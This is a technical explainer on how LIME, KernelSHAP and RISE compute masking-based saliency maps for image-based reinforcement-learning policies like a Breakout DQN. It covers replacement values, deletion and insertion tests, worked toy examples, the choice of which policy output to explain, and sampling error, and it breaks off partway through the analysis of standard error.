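# LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE: how masking-based explanations work and how far they can be trusted on image-based policies

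## Explaining an image-based policy by masking its input

Masking shows which parts of an image a neural network's output depends on by hiding a part, running the network again, and recording how much the output changes. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE repeat this many times, hiding different parts on each run, and use the recorded outputs to compute an importance score for each part. Researchers first used LIME and SHAP, the family to which KernelSHAP belongs, on classifiers, which attach a label to an input. They were later applied to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to act by trial and reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in that field.

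### One decision in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks above. Each brick disappears when hit and earns points. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play this and six other games from the screen alone. Their deep Q-network (DQN) takes the last four frames as input, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that four frames let the network pick up movement. Other groups adopted the format, and *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018), which compares trained agents across Atari games, calls it canonical.

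Suppose the ball is dropping towards the left, the agent moves the paddle left, and we want to know which parts of the image led to that action. The agent chooses its action using a policy, a function that maps what it observes (here four frames) to an action or to scores for the possible actions. A DQN scores each action with a Q-value, the network's estimate of the future reward from taking that action in the current state. If the Q-values are 5.0 for left, 4.4 for staying put and 4.1 for right (illustrative figures, like those in the tables below), the agent moves the paddle left because that action has the highest Q-value.

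A Q-value mixes two quantities. The state-value V(s) measures how good the current state s is whatever the agent does next; formally, it is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage is what remains for a particular action a:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An agent that always takes the top action has a state-value equal to its top Q-value, 5.0 here, so its chosen action always has an advantage of zero. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced a network that estimates state-value and advantage separately. It subtracts the average over actions instead, because that made training more stable. This gives left an advantage of 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5. This version suits the present question better because it measures how far left stands out from the other actions.

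Now for the masking. One first divides the image into regions, groups of pixels that stay or go together. A region may be a cell of a regular grid or a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. A mask m is a pattern with a 1 for every region to keep and a 0 for every region to hide. Something has to fill the gap, and that filling is the replacement value r: black, grey, a blurred copy of the image, noise, or a mean image. For an image x, the network then receives, pixel by pixel,

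m · x + (1 − m) · r

Two masks, one over the ball and one over the upper bricks, might give these outputs:

| Input | Q(left) | Q(stay) | Q(right) | Average | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Ball hidden | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Upper bricks hidden | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A saliency map is an image-sized map of importance scores for one output, and different outputs can give different maps. Hiding the bricks lowers the Q-value of left by 2.0 and hiding the ball lowers it by 1.1, so a map of Q-value drops ranks the bricks first. But the network still prefers left by the same margin when the bricks are hidden, and has no preference when the ball is hidden, so a map of the advantage would give all the importance to the ball. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining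 Atari Agents*, warn that studies of such agents often ignore this ambiguity. The difference also appears in real networks. When Wang and colleagues drew separate maps for the racing game Enduro, the state-value depended on the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display, while the advantage depended on the picture only when a car was directly ahead.

### What masking requires, and what it does to the image

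Making the table took three runs of the network and no knowledge of its internals. Anyone who can give a policy an image and read its output can do the same, whatever the architecture. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) presents this as the main advantage of its algorithm. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals because they compute the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. The derivative gives the effect of a very small change in a pixel, whereas masking measures the effect of removing a whole region.

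Masking replaces pixels rather than taking them away, because a network of this kind has no input for "unknown". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the definition of absence among the choices that most affect an explanation. In Breakout, for example, the background is black, so painting the upper bricks black produces a picture of a wall with a hole in it. A lower Q-value is the right response to that picture, since fewer bricks mean fewer points to win. A grey square avoids this problem but adds new edges and a new colour. For this reason Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, preferred a local blur, which smears the ball and leaves its position uncertain. They blurred only the current frame. Anyone masking a stack of four frames must also decide which frames to mask, because a ball hidden in the latest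 frame may still be visible in the other three.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) raise a more general objection in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. The game draws every frame from an underlying state (ball position, paddle position, bricks left), and a masked frame usually matches no such state. The network then receives an image unlike any in its training, and part of the change in its output may be due to the unfamiliar image rather than the missing ball.

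### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it identifies what the policy depends on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person expects. Stability is how little an explanation changes when recomputed with different random draws or after a slight change to the input.

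An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. A map that highlighted the cow would look right to a person but misdescribe the network. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two gradient-based heatmaps, one tight around the fingers and one spread over the whole hand and a little beyond. The tight one looks more precise, but when the network received only the area that map marked, the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average, because it had also been using the rest of the hand.

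An edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes, produces a map that is stable but unfaithful. Every time it is run on the Breakout frame, it returns the same crisp outlines around the ball, paddle and bricks, the objects a viewer expects to matter. But the filter doesn't use the policy, so it would return the same picture for an untrained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that an edge detector's output was strikingly similar to published saliency maps. Some real explanation methods also come close to ignoring the network. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, the maps from a method named Guided Backpropagation did not change, while plain gradients did, as they should.

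Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has an independent account of what a trained network does. A map can therefore be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell", as Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) write in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They rebuild the Atari console as a program whose every step is known, so that explanation methods can be checked against a known answer. This provides ground truth about the console but not about a network that plays on it, so researchers mostly use indirect tests for such networks.

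### Deletion and insertion tests

The most common of these tests are the two that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed with RISE. The deletion test ranks the pixels by the map's scores, then replaces them in small batches, starting with the top-ranked, and records the network's output after each batch until the whole image has been replaced. If the map ranks the right pixels first, the output drops early. The score is the area under the curve of output against the share of pixels deleted, and lower is better.

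Take the advantage of left as the output, divided by its value on the full image so that the curve starts at 1. Two maps of the same decision might give:

| Share of pixels deleted | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map that ranks the ball first | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| Map that ranks the bricks first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.60 |

The areas come from the trapezoidal rule, which *FRInGe* (2026) also uses. The area for each step is its width times the average of the heights at its two ends, and the total is the sum over all steps. For the upper row, that is 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.30. Real tests use much smaller steps. The official RISE code, as *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) describes it, removes 1% of the pixels at a time, or 502 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

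The insertion test instead starts from a fully blurred or otherwise obscured image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a high area is good. If the ball-first map gave 0.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, its insertion area would be 0.70. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give 0.40 here.

Both tests need a replacement value, so they share the problem described above. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas could make a classifier report a balloon, so they used blur for insertion. They kept a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* adds that deletion can reward the shape of the removed area instead of its content. The deletion test is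 also somewhat circular, because it scores a map by hiding pixels and measuring the effect on the output, which is how a masking method builds the map in the first place. Huber and colleagues dropped the deletion test for that reason and kept insertion.

Different tests of faithfulness can also disagree. Suppose either of two regions is enough to make the policy move the paddle left, but a map highlights only one of them. The policy still moves left when only that region is kept, so the map does well on a test that keeps the highlighted pixels. It does badly on a test that deletes them, because the other region still makes the policy move left. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard criteria of these two kinds can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, and they argue that the intended use of the explanation must determine which criterion applies. A claim that a map is faithful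 is therefore incomplete without the test and the replacement value.

### Why two maps of one policy can differ

Two people can explain the same output of the same network and get different maps. The simplest cause is chance. A 7 × 7 grid over the Breakout frame has 49 regions and 2⁴⁹ possible masks, about 563 trillion. No one can run them all, so the algorithms draw a random sample, and another sample gives a somewhat different map. In *Supplementary material for "RISE"* (2018), Petsiuk and colleagues show failure cases where specks of importance remain scattered over the background, which they attribute partly to using only a subset of the masks. Such differences are estimation error, and using more masks shrinks them.

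More masks will not help if the two people masked differently, for example if one used black squares and the other used blurred superpixels. One map may then be a good estimate of what the policy does when the ball disappears, and the other of what it does when the ball's position becomes vague. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two such maps is correct is usually ill-posed, and that seems right as long as nobody has specified what kind of absence they care about.

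The state may also have changed between the two maps, even by a single frame, in which case a difference between them can be accurate. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Breakout agent that tunnels through one side of the wall to get the ball behind it. The tunnel's location became important within one frame and stayed important until the tunnel was finished. A faithful map has to jump when the policy's dependence on part of the image jumps. But not every jump is so easy to interpret. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick pattern so that the tunnel lay on the other side, the bright patch on the map did not move with it. Finding out which cause is responsible for a difference requires holding the other two fixed, starting with a repeat on the same frame with the same settings and new random draws.

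### From one decision to a whole game

Everything so far would apply to a classifier with little change, but a policy's output also affects its next input. If the agent moves the paddle left, the following frames show the paddle further left and, a moment later, the ball on a different course. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second makes 900 decisions a minute, which together produce one final score. Mnih and colleagues note that feedback on an action may arrive only after many thousands of time-steps. Decisions also differ in importance. In Enduro, steering left or right hardly matters on an empty road but matters a great deal just before a collision. Saulières accordingly separates explanations of a single action from explanations of a sequence of actions or of a whole policy. A saliency map for "left" explains a single action. It may be entirely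 right about this frame without showing which parts of the image the agent needs in order to score well. Finding that out requires closed-loop tests, in which the agent goes on playing with part of its input altered and the experimenter measures the result of the whole episode.

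## How LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE compute an explanation

LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE run a network on many masked versions of an image and combine the outputs into one score per region or pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove part of the input, which output to look at, and how to summarise the results. The three methods here differ most in how they summarise the results. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs, KernelSHAP computes Shapley values, and RISE takes the mean output over the masks that leave a region visible.

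A small example shows what these summaries do. Divide a Breakout screen into three regions (ball, paddle and scoreboard) and suppose that a policy's score for "left" depends on them as follows:

| Visible | Score with scoreboard hidden | Score with scoreboard visible |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ball nor paddle | 0 | 0 |
| Ball only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Paddle only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ball and paddle | 0.8 | 0.8 |

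The ball and the paddle raise the score far more together than separately, because the policy needs both positions to choose which way to move. Masking the scoreboard never changes the score. Three regions give only eight masks, so we can run them all and avoid sampling error, which the next section covers. Below, M is the number of regions and v(S) is the score when only the regions in the set S are visible.

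### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME builds a surrogate model, which is simple enough to read and approximates the network around one input.

For an image, LIME first uses a standard segmentation algorithm to group the pixels into superpixels. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per superpixel. The surrogate takes this list as its input because a person can make sense of ten superpixel weights but not thousands of pixel weights.

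LIME then draws random lists. For each one, Ribeiro and colleagues first pick at random how many superpixels to keep, and then which ones. If a coin toss decided whether to keep each of 49 regions, about 95% of the masks would leave between 18 and 31 regions visible. When the number is random, masks that leave two regions visible are as common as masks that leave 25. The fit adds up errors over all the masks drawn, so more common kinds of mask have more influence on the result.

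For each list, LIME fills in the hidden superpixels, runs the network and records the output. Ribeiro and colleagues filled them with grey. Lundberg and Lee, who developed KernelSHAP, describe LIME as using the average of neighbouring pixels, and Huber and colleagues used black for their Atari agents. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "LIME" what replaced the hidden superpixels. Both the filling and the segmentation can change the map.

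Each masked image also gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original image, z is the masked one, and D is a distance. For images Ribeiro and colleagues use the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, LIME chooses the weights w of a linear model

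g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M

so as to minimise the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g)² over all the masks, where f(z) is the network's output and zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if not. To keep the explanation short, the user sets a maximum number K of superpixels with non-zero weights. Finding the best K exactly is too expensive. LIME therefore selects them with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, and then refits the selected ones by ordinary least squares. In their image examples Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10.

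Now take the Breakout example, give all eight masks equal weight, and drop the limit K. The best-fitting surrogate is

g = −0.125 + 0.45 · ball + 0.35 · paddle + 0 · scoreboard

Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, prove that an equally weighted fit over all masks returns each region's Banzhaf value, a quantity from game theory:

βᵢ = (1 / 2^(M−1)) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out region i

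This is the average rise in the score when region i becomes visible, with every pattern of the other regions counted equally. The proof uses the fact that, over all masks, any two regions have the same setting in half the masks and opposite settings in the other half. Each region's weight can therefore be calculated separately, as the mean score with the region visible minus the mean score with it hidden. For the ball, that is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

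The distance weights change these numbers. If D² is the number of hidden regions and σ² is 1, the full image has a weight of 1.00, a mask that hides one region 0.37, a mask that hides two 0.14, and the empty image 0.05. With these weights, the same eight outputs give the ball 0.57, the paddle 0.47 and the scoreboard 0. The ball's value rises because masks close to the full image usually show the paddle, and the ball adds more when the paddle is visible. As σ shrinks, the ball and paddle values approach 0.70 and 0.60, which are the drops from hiding only the ball or only the paddle in the full image. As σ grows, they return to 0.45 and 0.35. The smaller σ is, the more the explanation reflects the effect of removing one region from the actual frame, rather than the region's effect across various mostly hidden frames.

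The example also shows two ways LIME can mislead even when it samples every mask. First, with K = 1 the lasso keeps the ball and drops the paddle, although the score falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the paddle disappears. Second, a linear model cannot represent the interaction between the ball and the paddle. The equally weighted surrogate misses all eight scores by 0.125, too low for the full image and too high for the ball alone. It still accounts for 84% of the variance in the scores, so a user who saw only that figure might think the fit was nearly complete.

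Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled outputs and showing users the result. They also note that superpixels cannot explain some behaviour, such as that of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so it can't be attributed to any one superpixel.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, started from the observation that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a constant φ₀ plus a contribution φᵢ for each feature that is present. They then set out three conditions for the contributions:

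- *Local accuracy:* φ₀ and the contributions add up to the network's output for the input in question.
- *Missingness:* a feature that is absent from the input gets a contribution of zero.
- *Consistency:* if the network changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's contribution doesn't fall.

Only one set of contributions meets all three, and it consists of the Shapley values. Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's profit among its members. For region i,

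φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out region i

The second bracket is what region i adds when the regions in S are already visible. If we reveal the regions one at a time, there are M! possible orders, and in |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! of them the regions in S come before i and all the others after it. The factor in front is the fraction of orders where this happens, so φᵢ is what region i adds on average over all orders.

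In the Breakout example, the ball adds 0.2 in the three orders where it comes before the paddle and 0.7 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The paddle adds 0.1 or 0.6, for an average of 0.35. The scoreboard adds nothing in any order. The three Shapley values sum to 0.8, the difference between the outputs for the full image and the empty one.

These values match those from equally weighted LIME, but only because two regions matter here. With two regions, each comes first half the time and second half the time under either method. The LIME surrogate still does not satisfy local accuracy, because its constant is −0.125 and it therefore predicts 0.675 for the full image.

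Using the Shapley formula directly means evaluating every combination for every region. Lundberg and Lee found that a weighted linear fit gives the same numbers. Like LIME, KernelSHAP records the outputs for a set of masks and fits a linear model to them, but it has no penalty, and the weight of a mask depends only on the number s of regions it leaves visible:

π(s) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

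C(M, s) is the number of masks that leave s regions visible. For s = 0 and s = M, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must match the outputs for the empty image and the full image exactly. In practice, this means constraining φ₀ to equal the output for the empty image and the contributions to add up to the output for the full image minus φ₀.

With three regions, the six remaining masks all have the weight 2 / (3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3, and we can do the fit by hand. When only the ball is visible, the model predicts φ_ball and the score is 0.2, so the error is φ_ball − 0.2. When only the ball is hidden, the model predicts 0.8 − φ_ball, because the contributions must add up to 0.8. The score is 0.1, so the error is 0.7 − φ_ball. The errors for the other four masks can be written without φ_ball, so the best fit for the ball is the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.7, which is 0.45. The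 same calculation gives 0.35 for the paddle and 0 for the scoreboard. These values add up to 0.8, so they already satisfy the constraint.

Why the fit returns Shapley values for any number of regions is easiest to see from the closed-form solution that Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, work out for the regression. If one puts the kernel weights into it, the difference between the contributions of two regions i and j becomes

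φᵢ − φⱼ = (1 / (M − 1)) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})] / C(M − 2, |S|), summed over all sets S that leave out both

This expression is an average of score differences. Each one is the score with region i revealed alongside a set of other regions, minus the score with j revealed in place of i. The differences are averaged over all sets of one size, then over the sizes, with equal weight for each size. The difference between two Shapley values equals the same expression. Both sets of contributions also have the same total, so they must be identical. For the ball and the paddle, the score difference is 0.1 both without the scoreboard and with it, which matches 0.45 − 0.35.

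Other weights would not give the Shapley values. Far more masks show about half of the regions than show nearly all or nearly none, and the kernel compensates by giving each mask near the extremes more weight. On a 7 × 7 grid, about 23% of masks drawn in proportion to their weights leave exactly one region visible or hide exactly one. Such a mask would almost never occur if a coin toss decided whether to show each region. On a grid of this size, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the masks, so it returns an estimate of the Shapley values. Covert and Lee point out that the standard software also allows a lasso-type penalty. Using it gives sparser contributions that no longer target the Shapley values exactly.

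The mathematics guarantees that KernelSHAP divides the scores v(S) in one particular way, but not that the scores are meaningful. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the network's expected output given the visible features. If the ball in Breakout is hidden, this means averaging the network's output over the positions the ball might have, given the rest of the frame. That is hard to compute, so they offer two approximations. One fills the hidden region with pieces of other images, ignoring what is visible, and averages the outputs. The other runs the network once, with a single average filling. A neural network's output for an average picture is generally not its average output, and in Breakout the average picture would show a faint smear in place of a ball. The definition and the two approximations each give a different v, and hence different Shapley values for the same network and frame.

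### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) fits no model. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel λ as the expected output over random masks, given that the mask leaves λ visible:

S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

I is the image, M is now a random mask rather than the number of regions, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. A pixel gets a high value if the masked images that include it tend to get high scores.

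RISE builds each mask from a small grid, 7 × 7 in the original experiments, and sets each cell to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. Switching every pixel on or off independently would allow an astronomical number of masks and cover the image in fine speckle, which can make a network's output jump. RISE enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, using bilinear interpolation to blend neighbouring cells, and then crops an image-sized window at a random position. For an 84 × 84 Atari frame, each cell covers 12 × 12 pixels, the enlarged grid measures 96 × 96, and the window can shift by up to 12 pixels along each axis. The cell boundaries therefore fall in different places from mask to mask, and the resulting map is smooth instead of blocky.

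After N masks M₁ to M_N, RISE computes

S(λ) = (1 / (pN)) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

RISE computes its saliency map by multiplying each mask by the score it produced and summing the results. Dividing by pN, the expected number of masks in which a pixel is visible, turns the sum into an average. Smoothing gives masks values between 0 and 1. Where a mask is 0.5, the pixel appears at half its brightness, and the mask counts half towards that pixel's average. A mask value of 0 turns the pixel black, so black is the original algorithm's built-in replacement value.

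The Breakout example uses whole regions in place of pixels and p = 0.5. Four of the eight masks show the ball. Their scores are 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, so the formula gives the ball 2.0 / (0.5 · 8) = 0.50. The paddle gets 0.45. Four masks also show the scoreboard, with scores 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, so it gets 1.1 / 4 = 0.275.

RISE thus gives a positive score to something that the policy ignores. This isn't sampling error, since we ran every mask. The scoreboard happens to be visible in half of the masks that show the ball and the paddle, and those masks have high scores for reasons unrelated to it. RISE averages the scores while the region is visible and never subtracts the average while it is hidden. For the scoreboard that average is 0.275 too, so the subtraction would give 0. For the ball it would give 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, and for the paddle 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, the same as equally weighted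 LIME. In general,

RISE score = mean score over all masks + (1 − p) · (mean when visible − mean when hidden)

With p = 0.5, the ball's RISE score of 0.50 is the mean score, 0.275, plus half its LIME weight of 0.45. On the same masks, RISE and equally weighted LIME therefore rank the regions in the same order and differ only in zero point and scale. However, a RISE score of zero doesn't mean that a region has no effect. A region whose presence lowers the score would get a negative weight from LIME but may get a positive score from RISE, below the mean. Software that stretches a map from its lowest to its highest value before displaying it hides this problem, because the scoreboard then appears as 0. But it also stretches the map of a policy that depends on no particular region, so small differences in that map fill the whole display range too.

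Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE in 2018 on image classifiers, not policies. On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet50 classifier, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 (lower is better), against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's gradients. Its insertion area was 0.727 (higher is better), against 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE also led on both tests with an older classifier, VGG16. Another test, the "pointing game", checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that people drew around the object. On one collection of photographs, RISE hit the box 87.3% of the time with VGG16, against 80.0% for the next-best method. With ResNet50 it scored 88.9%, slightly behind the 90.6% of a gradient-free method that reads the network's internal activations. These results don't isolate the effect of the averaging formula, because RISE used 8,000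 masks on ResNet50 while LIME used 1,000, and LIME was also tied to superpixels. When Huber and colleagues compared RISE, LIME and three other methods on Atari agents in 2021, no method was best in every situation.

### The same scores, three different questions

In a second version of the example, the score for "left" is 1 if all three regions are visible and 0 otherwise. The regions are interchangeable, so every method must give them equal values, but those values differ between methods.

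KernelSHAP gives each region 1/3, because the contributions have to add up to 1. Each region adds 0 when it is the only one visible and 1 when it is the last to be made visible. The midpoint is 1/2, which would give a total of 1.5 for the three regions, so the constraint lowers each contribution by 1/6. Equally weighted LIME has no such constraint. Making the ball visible changes the score only if the paddle and the scoreboard are both already visible, which is one of the four possible patterns for those two regions, so the ball gets 1/4. The three weights add up to 3/4, and the surrogate predicts 1/2 for the full image, where the true score is 1. RISE also gives 1/4. It doesn't subtract the average score when a region is hidden, but that score is always 0 here, so subtracting it would change nothing.

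| Method, all eight masks | Ball | Paddle | Scoreboard | Each region, if all three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.25 |
| LIME, distance weights with σ² = 1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.33 |
| RISE, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.25 |

These rows are all correct, but the methods measure different quantities. Equally weighted LIME measures how much the score rises, on average, when a region appears in a randomly masked image. With distance weights, it measures this for images close to the original. KernelSHAP measures the region's share of the difference in score between the full image and the empty one. RISE measures the average score in images that show the region. All of these are reasonable to measure, but a person looking at a heatmap usually has something like the LIME or KernelSHAP quantity in mind, and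 may read a RISE map as if it showed one of those.

The differences come from interactions between regions. If each region added a fixed amount, LIME (with enough masks and no limit K) and KernelSHAP would both recover those amounts, however they weighted the masks. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weights with LIME's exponential ones and found that the choice strongly affects how non-linear effects are shared out. With three regions, KernelSHAP and equally weighted LIME can differ only by the same amount for every region, but with four or more they can also rank the regions differently, because equal weighting puts the most total weight on medium-sized masks and KernelSHAP does not.

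Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods hide features in the same way and draw the same kind of masks. Our table suggests that the methods must also summarize the outputs in the same way, because its four rows differ even though they all use the same masks and outputs.

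### Choosing which output of the policy to explain

In all of these formulas f is a single number. An image classifier offers an obvious candidate, the probability of the class in question. A policy offers several, and Covert and colleagues point out that one can explain virtually any function of a model's output in this way. The choice is up to the user, and it changes what the map is about:

| Output | What the map then shows |
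|---|---|
| Q-value of left | What makes moving left from this state seem valuable |
| Advantage of left | What makes left better than the other actions |
| Probability of left | What makes the policy likely to pick left |
| Change in a continuous movement | What the movement as a whole depends on |
| Movement along the original direction | What pushes the movement the way it went |

The action being explained has to stay the same under every mask. If the policy chose left on the unmasked frame, the method records the score of left for each masked frame, even if the policy would choose another action there. Recording the highest Q-value for each masked frame would produce a map of the state-value instead.

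For Shapley values, RISE scores, and LIME weights without the limit K, the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations. The Q-value of left is the average Q-value plus the advantage of left, so with the same masks, its map is the map of the average plus the map of the advantage. As the bricks in the previous section showed, the map of the average can obscure the map of the advantage. The same runs of the network provide both maps, because each run returns all the Q-values.

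There is an additional reason to avoid raw Q-values with RISE. Suppose the scores in our example are advantages and the state is worth 3 points whatever is visible, so each Q-value is the advantage plus 3. LIME puts the extra 3 into its constant and KernelSHAP puts it into φ₀, so the contributions stay at 0.45, 0.35 and 0. RISE adds 3 to every score and returns 3.50, 3.45 and 3.275, which gives the irrelevant scoreboard 94% of the ball's score.

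An importance score can also combine the changes for all the actions. In the Atari maps of Greydanus and colleagues, described in the previous section, the importance of a spot is half the sum of the squared changes in the network's outputs for all the actions. Huber and colleagues applied this formula to Q-values. In the previous section's table of Q-values, hiding the upper bricks lowered all three values by 2.0, which gives ½ · (4 + 4 + 4) = 6. Hiding the ball lowered them by 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives 0.75. The bricks score eight times as high as the ball, although hiding them doesn't change the preference for left. Huber and colleagues also found that these maps changed little when they randomised the weights of the network's last layer, which has the greatest impact on the decision. When they used only the chosen action in the formula, the maps depended much more on that layer.

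Many policies output action probabilities directly. For a DQN, the softmax function gives something similar by turning the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result, so softmax removes the state-value, as the advantage does. Applied to the same table, it gives the action "left" a probability of 0.51 both on the full frame and without the upper bricks, and 0.33 without the ball.

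Probabilities can make a map misleading because they change little near 0 and 1, even when the underlying scores change a lot. If a policy has two actions whose scores differ by 8, it picks the higher-scoring one with a probability of 0.9997. If hiding the ball cuts the difference to 4, the probability is still 0.98, so the map shows almost nothing although half of the margin is gone. Probabilities can also make regions interact when their effects on the scores are independent. Suppose the ball and the paddle each raise the difference between the scores by 2, from a starting point of −4. The probability is 0.02 with neither, 0.12 with one, and 0.50 with both, so the ball seems to add 0.10 on its own and 0.38 next to the paddle. Covert and colleagues mention the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement, as an alternative. On that scale the ball adds 2 in both cases,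 and all the versions of LIME and KernelSHAP above would agree. When two regions seem to interact in a probability map, it is therefore worth checking whether they still do so in the log-odds.

A robot policy often has no list of actions to choose from. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which maps camera images and a written instruction to movements, outputs several numbers at once for the motion of the arm and the gripper. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE can't explain this vector directly, so it has to be reduced to a single number. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) proposes a score closely related to RISE. It computes the policy's original action, blurs random parts of the input, leaving each part unblurred with probability p, and compares the resulting actions with the original. For a recorded video it does this on every s-th frame, so the total computation is the number of those frames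 times the number of masks times the computation for one run of the policy. *STAR* (2026) holds the direction of the selected action fixed and measures how much of the new action points in that direction. It takes the gradient of this measure, which would work equally well for masking.

The two conversions can disagree. Suppose the arm moves 10 mm left on the full image. With one mask it stays still, with a second it moves 10 mm left and 10 mm up, and with a third it moves 20 mm left. Each movement is 10 mm away from the original, so a map based on distance treats the three masks alike. Measured along the original direction, the movements are 0, 10 and 20 mm, which shows that the region hidden by the first mask supported the leftward movement, the second made no difference to it, and the third held it back. Distance is therefore suited to finding everything that affects the movement, including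 whatever stops the arm from drifting upwards, while the fixed direction is suited to explaining why the arm went left. Distance also depends on units when the vector mixes millimetres, degrees and the opening of the gripper. Measuring the rotation in radians instead of degrees, for example, would make it count for much less. If the question is only about the gripper, the simplest solution is to explain the gripper value alone.

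## Analysis and repeated runs: how random sampling changes the result

Two maps of the same policy can differ for several reasons. The random choice of masks is the easiest to study, because researchers can measure its effect just by repeating the run, without knowing the correct map.

The standard error of an average is its typical distance from the value that infinitely many draws would give. For N independent draws it is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of a single draw, so halving it takes four times as many masks. This rule applies directly to RISE, which is an average, and with enough masks it also holds for the weights that LIME and KernelSHAP fit. Differences in standard error between methods and settings at the same N come mainly from s, which can vary by orders of magnitude.

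### RISE on the Breakout example

The example with the ball, paddle and scoreboard is small enough that we can calculate s exactly. We calculated the figures in this subsection and the next from the example's eight outputs; they are not published results.

With p = 0.5, RISE gives each visible region twice the mask's score. A mask that shows the ball but not the paddle adds 0.4 to the difference between the ball's and paddle's scores, and one that shows the paddle but not the ball subtracts 0.2. Each kind makes up a quarter of all masks. The other half show both or neither and leave the difference unchanged. The mean is 0.4/4 − 0.2/4 = 0.05, which matches the difference between the exact RISE scores of 0.50 and 0.45. The mean square is (0.16 + 0.04)/4 = 0.05, so the standard deviation per mask is √(0.05 − 0.05²), or about 0.218.

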